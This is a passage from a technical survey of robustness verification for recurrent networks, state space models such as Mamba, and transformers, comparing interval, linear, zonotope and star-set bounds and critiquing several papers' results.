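| $r$ | After 4 steps | After 14 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1.00 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.11 | 1.18 | 910 | none |

At 4 steps the three cases look much alike, so results on short sequences are a poor guide to long ones.

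### Where the growth factor comes from

In a vanilla RNN, the interval rule adds up the incoming half-widths, weighted by the absolute recurrent weights. Tanh then multiplies it by at most $s$, the steepest slope of the curve on that range. If $w(t)$ is the largest half-width among the neurons and every frame coordinate may move by $\epsilon$, the recursion gives an upper bound with

$$r=s\,\max_i\sum_j|U_{ij}|,\qquad d=s\,\epsilon\,\max_i\sum_j|W_{ij}|.$$

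The slope $s$ is 1 at zero but at most 0.42 on the range from 1 to 1.2, so saturated neurons damp the growth. But as a range widens, it may include steeper parts of the curve, which also raises $r$. A tanh state can't leave $[-1,1]$, so its bound stops growing once it covers that interval, but a bound that wide is useless.

For an LSTM's cell state, the forget gate takes the place of $r$. The gate is always below 1, so the width should level off. But to remember an early word, the network needs a gate close to 1, which makes the limit $d/(1-r)$ large unless $d$ is very small. Interval bounds still certified the LSTM in Jia and colleagues' memory task, presumably because training had made $d$ almost zero for the words the LSTM should ignore.

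This picture treats the gate as a constant. Suppose the gate lies within $\varphi$ of $f$, and the old cell state lies within $w$ of $m$. Their product can then move by as much as

$$(f+\varphi)\,w+|m|\,\varphi.$$

With $f=0.9$, $d=0.02$ and a fixed gate, the width levels off at 0.2. If the gate can move by 0.02 and the cell state is centred on 2, the limit rises to $0.06/0.08=0.75$. The gate also depends on the hidden state, so $\varphi$ grows with $w$. If $\varphi$ increases by 0.1 for every unit of $w$, the term $|m|\varphi$ adds another 0.2 to the growth factor, which then exceeds 1 even though the gate itself never exceeds 1.

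The recursion also ignores the inputs that the two factors share. A GRU shows the effect in its simplest form, because it uses one gate $a$ to average the old state $h$ with a new candidate $c$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=a\,h+(1-a)\,c.$$

If $h$ and $c$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so does their weighted average $ah + (1-a)c$. But interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $1-a$ as unrelated. For a gate between 0.5 and 0.9, it multiplies $h$ by 0.9 and $c$ by 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 1.4. The next step gives 1.76, and the bound approaches 5. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, give the general factor for this limit as $(1-a_{\min})/(1-a_{\max})$. In one of the models they trained, interval bounds on the state settled at about 95 times the bound that keeps the link between $a$ and $1-a$.

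### Real sensitivity and loose bounds

A widening bound may be telling the truth. Take a single neuron with

$$h(t)=\tanh\left(1.2\,h(t-1)+x(t)\right),\qquad |x(t)|\le0.02.$$

A constant input of 0.02 drives the state to 0.62 after 14 steps, and a constant input of −0.02 drives it to −0.62. Interval bounds give exactly this range. A better verifier could not narrow it, because the network itself amplifies small changes.

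Now take two linear neurons with recurrent weights

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.6\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and let each receive a fresh perturbation of up to 0.02 at every step. The absolute weights in each row again add up to 1.2, so interval bounds reach 1.18 after 14 steps. But the matrix only rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. The true half-width after 14 steps is 0.14, and it never exceeds 0.16.

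Backward substitution finds the true value because it takes absolute values only at the end, so length alone doesn't loosen linear bounds. In a nonlinear network, each step adds the gap between its bounding lines, and later steps may shrink or amplify that gap.

An example in Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, consists of nothing but looseness. A small ReLU network reads two numbers between 0 and 1 and updates its output by

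$$z(t)=\text{ReLU}\left(\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+z(t-1)\right).$$

The second inner term is always at least as large as the first, so the output stays at zero. Interval bounds don't capture this relationship, and they give upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps. DeepPoly's linear bounds grow half as fast, to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so they can prove that the output stays below 2 for three steps but not for five.

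### Sets that the state never leaves

A verifier can avoid bounding the state step by step if it finds an invariant, a set that the state provably never leaves. In the recursion with $r=0.9$ and $d=0.02$, the interval $[-0.2,0.2]$ is an invariant. A state inside it is at most $0.9\times0.2+0.02=0.2$ in magnitude after the next step, so one check covers sequences of any length.

An invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no permitted update can leave. If it also contains no state that violates the property, the proof is complete. This works best when the permitted inputs stay much the same from step to step. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) examines such a case, a ReLU network that imitates people judging whether dots on a screen drift left or right. The network runs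 for 110 steps, but these fall into only three phases, and the inputs follow the same rules within each phase. A sentence has a different word at every step, so a single invariant for the whole sentence has to allow for a much wider range of inputs.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz built a general tool, RnnVerify, on this idea. It replaces the recurrent network with a feed-forward network of the same size and adds constraints that limit each state as a function of time, so the size of the problem doesn't depend on the sequence length. But an invariant may be too coarse to prove the property, in which case the tool has to refine it or stop without a proof.

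Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. One search starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states they lead to, until an update adds nothing new. The other starts with all possible states and repeatedly applies the update, until only states that satisfy the property remain. Either search may run out of time. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide every unbounded-time property of such systems, so some failures are unavoidable.

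### Following the exact set of states

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) process one step at a time but keep the exact set of reachable states, which they represent with star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and shared variables, but it can also impose linear constraints on those variables. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the method splits the star in two, keeping the neuron's value in the part where the input is positive and setting it to zero in the part where the input is negative.

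The exact method's bounds don't loosen, but the number of stars can grow exponentially. With $n$ hidden units, there can be up to $2^{nT}$ stars after $T$ steps. For one input to a small speaker-recognition network, the number of stars grew from 3 after 5 steps to 4,181 after 20, and the running time rose from 0.05 seconds to over 6 minutes. Other inputs never caused a split and took 0.02 seconds. On average, the exact method was about 10 times faster at 20 steps than an earlier exact tool that unrolls the network.

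An approximate version avoids splitting by enclosing each uncertain ReLU in a triangle. Tran and colleagues compared it with RnnVerify on 25 inputs. Each input was a vector of 40 numbers, repeated at every step, with changes of up to 0.01 allowed. The networks had one or two recurrent layers followed by five ordinary ones.

| Recurrent units | Steps | Proved by RnnVerify | Seconds | Proved with stars | Seconds |
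|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 5 | 25 | 16.7 | 23 | 0.04 |
| 2 + 2 | 20 | 25 | 8.3 | 9 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 13.4 | 24 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 150.8 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 4 + 4 | 5 | 25 | 6.1 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 4 + 4 | 20 | 8 | 2.6 | 21 | 509 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 22 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 14.4 | 17 | 10.6 |

Tran and colleagues summarise the approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster, but in the table, stars took almost 200 times longer than RnnVerify on the 4 + 4 network at 20 steps, though they also proved more. The speedups near 5,000 come from a cruder setting that estimates every neuron's range without solving linear programs. Across all tests, it proved 1,978 of 2,850 cases, compared with 2,463 for the setting in the table and 2,191 for RnnVerify.

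On the 2 + 2 network, the number of proofs with stars falls from 23 to 9 as the sequence grows from 5 to 20 steps, while on the network with 4 units it stays almost constant.

RnnVerify's perfect score on the 2 + 2 network is also somewhat suspect. On the small network used for the exact tests, it certified all 25 inputs, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still certified all 25 when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. Either some of its certificates are wrong or the two tools were solving different problems.

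### Recurrent controllers

The problem is harder when a recurrent network controls a machine, because the network's outputs affect its later inputs. Hosseini and colleagues verify systems in which one or more such agents act in an uncertain environment. Their method requires every part of the system to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, so an LSTM or a Mamba model would first need a piecewise-linear approximation.

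Their exact method writes all the steps as one mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for whether each ReLU is active. Bound propagation runs first and fixes as many of these variables as it can. In the example whose output is always zero, the interval bounds on $x_1+x_2$ show that its ReLU is always active, so the solver can drop that ReLU's variable. Even bounds too loose to prove a property can therefore speed up the exact proof. Hosseini and colleagues report that, on control tasks from two standard software libraries, proofs of properties over a fixed number of steps were up to 10 times faster than with the previous best method.

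Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead use hybrid zonotopes, which add noise terms that can only be −1 or 1. Each uncertain ReLU adds one such term, along with a few continuous terms and constraints. A single hybrid zonotope can thus represent exponentially many pieces, while its description grows only linearly with the number of uncertain ReLUs. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region is still difficult, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program.

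The same representation also works backwards, from an unsafe region to the initial states that lead there. Zhang and Xu mainly test the method on a model of two carts joined by springs, with one recurrent network of 4 units for the carts and another of 8 for the controller. By the fifth and last step, 9 ReLUs were uncertain. For larger problems, a user can limit the number of two-valued terms. The method then keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the rest.

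### State space models with fixed weights

State space models are recurrent networks without a tanh around the state update:

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,u_t.$$

In the simplest kind, called linear time-invariant, $A$ and $B$ are the same for every input and every step. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies interval bounds to such a model. If $\|A\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, $\|B\|$ is the same for $B$, and every embedding coordinate may move by $\delta$, then for $\|A\|<1$ the half-width of the state never exceeds

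$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|}{1-\|A\|}.$$

This is the limit $d/(1-r)$ again. Thapliyal also describes the interval bounds as exact and the condition $\|A\|<1$ as necessary, but both claims are too strong. The rotating matrix above has $\|A\|=1.2$, yet its true range stays small while the intervals grow. Even the intervals can settle when the condition fails. For a matrix with rows $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ and $d=0.02$, they settle at 0.12 and 0.04, although the first row sums to 1.5. Backward substitution also gives an exact bound on a linear model's score with little computation, because it involves no relaxation.

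The experiment used a toy classifier for toxic comments, with 8 state values and up to 64 words. A training penalty kept $\|A\|$ at 0.999, compared with 1.091 without it. At $\delta=0.0001$, intervals certified 59% of the correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41% without it. At $\delta=0.001$, the figures were 26% and 0.3%. Both values of $\delta$ are tiny, and the smaller is well below the typical distance between a word and a misspelling of it.

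The penalty clearly helps, but the effect of length is less clear. Thapliyal reports in one passage that the unpenalised model's certified share falls to zero by 32 words, and in another that it is still 42% at 64 words and then stays level. The second account matches the main results but not the predicted exponential growth. The formula also doesn't explain why the penalised model's ranges settle within 64 steps, because with $\|A\|=0.999$ the bound has reached only about 6% of its limit by then.

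Thapliyal also trained a larger state space classifier to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers from a language model. The proof doesn't cover this classifier. A simple linear classifier on the average word embedding matched or beat it at detection. The linear classifier is also easy to certify, contrary to Thapliyal's argument that only the recurrent design offers certification. Its score can change by at most $\delta$ times the sum of its absolute weights, however long the prompt is.

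### A bound for Mamba at every length

Mamba is a selective state space model, meaning that it computes its update from the current input. Humphries and Midgley study one coordinate of its state, which follows

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+(1-a_t)\,c_t,\qquad a_t=e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}.$$

The decay rate $\lambda>0$ is a fixed weight, while the timescale $\Delta_t>0$ and the target $c_t$ depend on the input. The update is the same weighted average as in a GRU. A small timescale puts $a_t$ close to 1, so the old state and any errors in it decay slowly.

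An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures how far the timescale can move in absolute terms. It grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit. Humphries and Midgley measure the relative change instead. Suppose that two runs start from the same state in $[-M,M]$, that their timescales never differ by more than a factor $e^\rho$, that their targets never differ by more than $\eta$, and that the second run's targets stay in $[-M,M]$. Then at every step

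$$|h_t-\tilde h_t|\;\le\;E=\eta+2M\left(e^\rho-1\right).$$

The proof turns on how much the perturbed timescale can change $a_t$. Humphries and Midgley show that

$$|a_t-\tilde a_t|\le(e^\rho-1)(1-a_t).$$

The gap between the runs then grows by the familiar recursion, with $r=a_t$ and $d=(1-a_t)E$. When the model forgets slowly ($a_t$ is close to 1), old error lasts longer, but each step adds little new error. The two effects cancel, so $d/(1-r)$ is always $E$.

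Suppose that $M=\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0$, that timescales can lie anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1, and that the input can change each timescale by at most 1%. The theorem limits the gap to about 0.02. A bound based on absolute changes must allow for a change of 0.001 at every step, even when the timescale is only 0.001. This bound levels off near 2, about a hundred times the theorem's limit.

Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to $\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$. So for small perturbations, any bound that uses only $M$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be at least about half as large as theirs.

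The theorem holds only when $a_t$ is real and between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to Mamba-3, whose state is complex-valued. Mamba's released code uses a slightly different input term, for which the bound also requires an upper limit on the timescale. Rounding can break the argument too, because in low-precision arithmetic $a_t$ may round to exactly 1, and the update is then no longer a weighted average.

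The experiments used two small models, each with two Mamba blocks, trained on one day of trading data for a single fund. One model kept its timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's standard formula, which has no positive lower limit. Humphries and Midgley bounded how far each block's output could move and tested sequences of up to 5,000 steps, 50 times the training length. In the first model, a bound based on absolute changes was tighter than the new bound for at most 8 steps. At 5,000 steps it was about 540 times looser if it didn't use the lower limit on timescales, but if it did, it levelled off at 22 to 23 times the new bound. In the second model, it was looser at every length, by a factor of about 20,000 at 5,000 steps.

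Attacks on the same blocks help separate real sensitivity from looseness. From 10 to 5,000 steps, the largest effect the attacks found grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, while the bound based on absolute changes grew by a factor of at least 445. Nearly all of the bound's growth was therefore probably looseness, although attacks may miss the worst case.

The new bound doesn't grow with length, but it is still 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the effects the attacks produced. It has to hold for every possible input to a block, and it assumes the worst case separately at each stage. For small perturbations, a bound that Humphries and Midgley computed around one known input was at most 12.7 times the attacks' effect.

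## Which techniques carried over to attention

A transformer carries no state from one time step to the next. Instead, each self-attention layer lets every position read from every other position directly. If $x_i$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $i$, the layer computes a query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vx_i$. It then combines them:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{S_{il}}},\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

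where $d$ is the length of a query. The second formula is the softmax. It turns the scores $S_{ij}$ into positive attention weights that add up to 1 for each $i$.

When the input varies, attention can multiply two varying quantities in two places, queries by keys and attention weights by values. These products have the form $xy$, which is simpler than the LSTM's $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, but there are far more of them. An attention layer of width 256 computes more than half a million for a 32-word input, about 400 times as many as the 14-step LSTM in POPQORN's digit experiment.

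### Closed-form planes instead of a search

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in 2020. Its basic design follows POPQORN, with linear bounds, a separate norm ball for each chosen word and a binary search for the radius. They also use POPQORN's term "cross-nonlinearity" for products of two varying quantities, and cite POPQORN to support the assumption that an attack may change only a few words.

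"Robustness Verification for Transformers" uses closed-form McCormick planes instead of POPQORN's gradient-descent search for bounding planes, which it describes as too inefficient for a network built around products.

The softmax needs more steps. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential with two lines, add these lines to bound the sum, bound the reciprocal of the sum with two more lines, and multiply the exponential by the reciprocal. The lower line for the exponential is a tangent, normally at the midpoint of the score's range $[l,u]$. On a wide range, that tangent would drop below zero, leaving the reciprocal without a finite bound. They therefore place the tangent point below $l+1$, which keeps the line positive.

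They avoid bounding a quotient $x/y$ directly because checking a plane at the four corners of the rectangle is enough for a product but not for a quotient. Their numerical example is wrong, because they place the smallest gap between the quotient and a plane at the interior point $(0.1,0.1)$, where the gap is 0, but the gap is −0.5 at the corner $(0.05,0.05)$. Checking the corners is still not enough for a quotient, since the smallest gap can lie partway along an edge.

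A two-word example shows how much the four steps loosen the bounds. If both scores range over $[0,0.1]$, the first word's weight lies between 0.475 and 0.525, and the recipe gives 0.474 to 0.530. If both range over $[0,1]$, the true range is 0.27 to 0.73, but the recipe gives 0.22 to 1.50, even though no attention weight can exceed 1. The exponential and the sum depend on the same score, and bounding them separately loses much of that connection. The interval rule Jia and colleagues used for attention gives the exact range here, but it doesn't record how the weight depends on the input.

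*GaLileo*, a later verifier, relaxes the softmax as a single function of all its scores. It certifies radii up to 3.24 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method does, in similar running time.

### Every position depends on every other

A recurrent state depends directly on only one new frame and the previous state, so a backward pass visits one earlier step at a time. After an attention layer, however, each position depends on all $n$ positions in its input. A purely backward verifier then needs coefficients for every pair of positions and every pair of sub-layers (single operations such as a linear map or a ReLU). For $m$ sub-layers, that requires on the order of $m^2n^2$ matrices.

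Shi and colleagues reduce the number to about $m^2n$ by combining two directions:

- Inside an attention layer, the verifier works forward. It writes the bounds on scores, weights and outputs directly as linear functions of the perturbed word embeddings, and stores the functions for the outputs.
- Outside attention, each operation acts on one position at a time, so the verifier works backwards and stays at that position. When it reaches the nearest attention layer, it substitutes the stored functions and arrives at the input in one step.

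They compared this mixture with the two pure versions on small transformers that classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews or of film-review sentences from SST. One word could change, with the change measured in the Euclidean norm:

| Pass | Yelp, average radius | Yelp, seconds | SST, average radius | SST, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
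| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The mixed pass is five to seven times as fast as the backward pass, and its bounds are almost as tight. The forward pass gives looser bounds because it multiplies the gap between the upper and lower bounds by the absolute values of the weights at every layer, so terms can't cancel as they do in the backward pass.

The saving depends on changing only a few words, because the stored functions have a separate block of coefficients for each perturbed position. POPQORN, by contrast, could perturb every frame with almost no extra computation.

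### Bounds that loosen with depth

In the main experiment, Shi and colleagues certified transformers with one to three layers. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the prediction. The distance to that word is an upper limit on the true robust radius. The next table gives Euclidean averages for changes to a single word:

| Data | Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest harmful word | Linear bounds ÷ nearest word |
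|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST | 3 | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

Each extra layer shrinks the interval radius by a factor of several hundred or more. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much more slowly, but most of it is still gone by the third layer on Yelp. The distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction hardly changes, which suggests that much of the decline comes from loose bounds. This isn't proof, because an embedding between real words might change the prediction at a smaller distance.

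The first layer is comparatively easy partly because, when only one word varies, most of its products have one constant factor, and a McCormick plane is exact for such products. With 32 words and a layer width of 256, about 8,400 of the half million query-key and weight-value products have two varying factors. In later layers every position varies, so both factors can vary in every product.

To get these results, Shi and colleagues also changed layer normalisation, which normally divides each vector by its standard deviation. They removed the division because the lower bound on the standard deviation can come close to zero, which makes the upper bound on the quotient very large. For a one-layer Yelp network, this raised the certified radius from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. The certificates for the modified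 networks do not cover transformers that keep standard normalisation.

### A better test of word rankings

Like POPQORN, Shi and colleagues used the radii to rank words, assuming that a smaller radius marks a more important word. POPQORN supported its rankings with a few example sentences, while Shi and colleagues could measure agreement with human judgments because SST labels the sentiment of individual words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They scored a word's importance by its distance from the neutral label, 2, giving scores from 0 to 2.

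Across 100 sentences, the words ranked most important by certified radius scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.47 for words with the largest gradient and 0.45 for words with the closest harmful replacement. Certified radii worked best for finding unimportant words, which scored 0.01, compared with 0.40 using gradients and 0.24 using the closest harmful replacement.

The architecture may have helped, because an LSTM's radii also reflect each word's position in the sequence, whereas in a transformer every word passes through the same number of layers. But the test covered only a one-layer network, and even the best picks scored low on a scale that goes up to 2.

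### One library for LSTMs and transformers

POPQORN and Shi and colleagues' transformer verifier each needed derivations specific to one architecture. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers derived each network's gradients by hand. Their library, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a graph of operations and has a bounding rule for each type of operation. An unrolled LSTM and a transformer are different graphs, but the LSTM's gate products and the transformer's attention products use the same multiplication rule, which Xu and colleagues took from the transformer verifier.

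The backward pass starts at the output and reaches each operation only after every later operation that uses its result, so all the coefficients for that result have already been added up. POPQORN had arranged this by hand for the LSTM's cell state, which feeds both the output gate's product and the next step's forget-gate product.

Xu and colleagues also found a simple way to compute the bound when an attacker may replace only a limited number of words. After the backward pass, the lower bound on the margin is a constant plus one term for each word. For each position, the verifier finds the replacement that lowers the bound most. If the largest possible reductions at four positions are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, an attacker limited to two replacements can lower the bound by up to 0.8. Xu and colleagues compute this total reduction by filling in a table word by word, although sorting the reductions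 would give the same answer. The method works for any architecture because it uses only the final linear expression.

The experiments used one-layer LSTMs and transformers on SST2, with substitution sets built the same way as Jia and colleagues'. The LSTM was bidirectional, and both networks had a hidden size of 64 and a maximum input length of 32 tokens. The table shows the percentage of sentences certified when an attacker may replace up to one word or up to six.

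| Network | Training | Bounds used to certify | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Up to 1 word (%) | Up to 6 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | Intervals | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | Linear, forward then backward | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | Intervals | Intervals | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | Intervals and linear bounds | Intervals, then linear | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | Intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
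| Transformer | Ordinary | Linear, forward then backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer | Intervals | Intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | Intervals and linear bounds | Intervals, then linear | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

With ordinary training, linear bounds certify 65% of the sentences for the transformer and none for the LSTM. A likely reason is that the verifier finds the ranges inside the network with a forward pass, whose errors build up over as many as 32 time steps in the LSTM but over only one layer in the transformer. POPQORN, which also uses linear bounds but finds these ranges with backward passes, certified some sentences for an ordinarily trained LSTM in tests by ARC's developers.

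This difference almost disappears after training on the bounds, when the transformer leads by 0.8 points, less than the LSTM's standard deviation of 1.4 points over five training runs. Training therefore matters far more here than the choice between recurrence and attention, as it did when Jia and colleagues trained several kinds of network on intervals.

The trained networks have identical figures for one and six words because Xu and colleagues used only intervals in the last epochs of training. Intervals ignore the limit on replacements, so the networks learned to withstand any number. When Xu and colleagues instead used linear bounds throughout and trained for one replacement, the transformer's certified accuracy fell from 77.0% for one word to 73.9% for six, and the LSTM's from 77.3% to 72.0%.

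The multiplication rule is also useful outside attention. Xu and colleagues used it to bound how much a network's loss can change when its weights change slightly. The rule applies there because a weight and the activation it multiplies can both vary, even in an ordinary feed-forward network.

### Zonotopes reached attention separately

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which passes zonotopes through the dot products and the softmax. *Cert-RNN* passed zonotopes through LSTM gates in the same year, but this similarity isn't evidence that DeepT borrowed from it. Bonaert and colleagues present their sets as an extension of the classical zonotope, which verifiers for feed-forward networks already used.

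DeepT also handles a case that is awkward for Cert-RNN. Cert-RNN has to enclose a Euclidean ball in a box, while DeepT's multi-norm zonotope has a second group of noise terms:

$$\hat x=c+A\varphi+B\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert\varphi\rVert_p\le1,\qquad \varepsilon_i\in[-1,1].$$

The terms in $\varphi$ represent the ball exactly, and relaxations add ordinary terms to $\varepsilon$.

Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. They also certified long texts in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Testing each variant would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. Part of the advantage over Shi and colleagues' forward pass probably comes from the zonotope, which gives each relaxation error its own noise term that may cancel in a later layer. The forward pass instead adds up the errors with absolute weights.

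Zonotopes still loosen as the number of layers grows. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passed zonotope-like sets through a synthetic four-layer transformer layer by layer. With a perturbation of 0.005, it could certify only 12.5% of one kind of query at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

The proposed remedy replaces all the earlier layers with one linear approximation around the original input, plus an allowance for the error. This restored every lost certificate, but the error allowance comes from only 30 sampled points. The error could be larger between those points, so these certificates aren't proofs. Prover also samples points, but it shifts its planes at the end to make them sound.

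### Turning a transformer back into a recurrent network

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) borrows most directly from the recurrent work. It builds on ARC, which handles insertions and deletions as well as substitutions but requires a network that reads one word at a time. Earlier transformer verifiers mainly covered changes to word embeddings, which can represent substitutions but not changes in length.

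In a decoder-only transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For a fixed query $q$, its output can therefore come from two running totals:

$$N_j=N_{j-1}+e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j,\qquad D_j=D_{j-1}+e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}.$$

After the last word, the output is $N_j/D_j$. The totals $N_j$ and $D_j$ act like a recurrent state, so a verifier can keep a separate box of possible totals for each number of edits, as ARC does for an LSTM. The equivalence in the title applies to only one layer.

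### What a 2026 verifier still uses

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) built a recent transformer verifier, BuFFeT, on Shi and colleagues' code. They kept the linear bounds, the search for the largest radius around a single word and, in their standard models, normalisation without dividing by the standard deviation. The feed-forward layers use ReLU.

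Shi and colleagues always use the same one of the two McCormick planes, but BuFFeT, by Liu and colleagues, mixes both, as α,β-CROWN already did. Liu and colleagues derive the mixture by writing the tighter of the two planes as a formula with a ReLU, then replacing the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The strongest version of BuFFeT tunes a separate $\alpha$ for each bound by gradient descent on the class margin and stops when the margin becomes positive.

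The mixture also resembles the one Prover uses for gate products, but Liu and colleagues credit the idea to verifiers for ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN, which uses the mixture for both LSTMs and vision transformers, certified more LSTM inputs than Prover even without branching. This suggests that techniques from transformer verifiers have also helped LSTM verification.

A simpler version of BuFFeT picks one of the two planes by comparing the magnitudes of the largest positive and largest negative values of their difference. As published, this rule always produces a tie, because the difference runs from $-ab$ to $ab$ when the factors have ranges of width $a$ and $b$. The rule nevertheless gave different results from the 2020 method in the experiments. The code may compute a narrower range that accounts for the dependence between query and key, or rounding may break the ties.

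Liu and colleagues compared their method with Shi and colleagues' on ten networks, with 140 tasks for each. The results were similar on one-layer networks, but on six-layer networks tuning the mixture gave certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model with four layers, the radii were up to 2.7 times as large. Tuning did worse than the old planes on only one of the 1,400 tasks. The larger gain in deeper networks fits the earlier count of products. The choice of plane matters only for products with two varying factors, and a one-layer network with a single varying word has few of these.

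A recent paper by Huang, Wei and colleagues, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also adjusts the planes. It proposes two families of bounds for attention's products. One takes tangents of quadratic bounds, and the other uses interpolation. But a better plane for each product can't remove all the looseness. In the two-word softmax example with scores in $[0,1]$, the best mixture of the two upper planes lowers the bound on the attention weight from 1.50 to 1.23, which is still above 1.

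### What stayed with recurrent networks

Prover's sampled planes have no obvious use in these attention products, because the McCormick planes already leave the least volume around a plain product. DeepPrism's changes to the fitting procedure also address gate products. The invariants that tools such as RnnVerify use for sequences of any length depend on a state that the network updates repeatedly, which a transformer encoder doesn't have.

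| Technique | Recurrent source | Fate in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with backward substitution | POPQORN | Shi and colleagues kept it outside attention and added a forward pass inside |
| Separate radii for words, used to rank them | POPQORN | Kept, and tested against human sentiment labels |
| Search for each plane by gradient descent | POPQORN | Replaced by closed-form planes |
| Planes fitted to sampled points | Prover, DeepPrism | Stayed with gate products |
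| Mixtures of planes tuned on the margin | Prover | Similar mixtures in Liu and colleagues' work, credited to ReLU verifiers |
| Zonotopes | *Cert-RNN* | Developed separately by Bonaert and colleagues |
| Interval training on word substitutions | Jia and colleagues | Carried over; Xu and colleagues added linear bounds |
| Counting insertions and deletions | ARC | Extended to one-layer decoder-only transformers |
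| Invariants for sequences of any length | RnnVerify | No direct counterpart in a transformer encoder |
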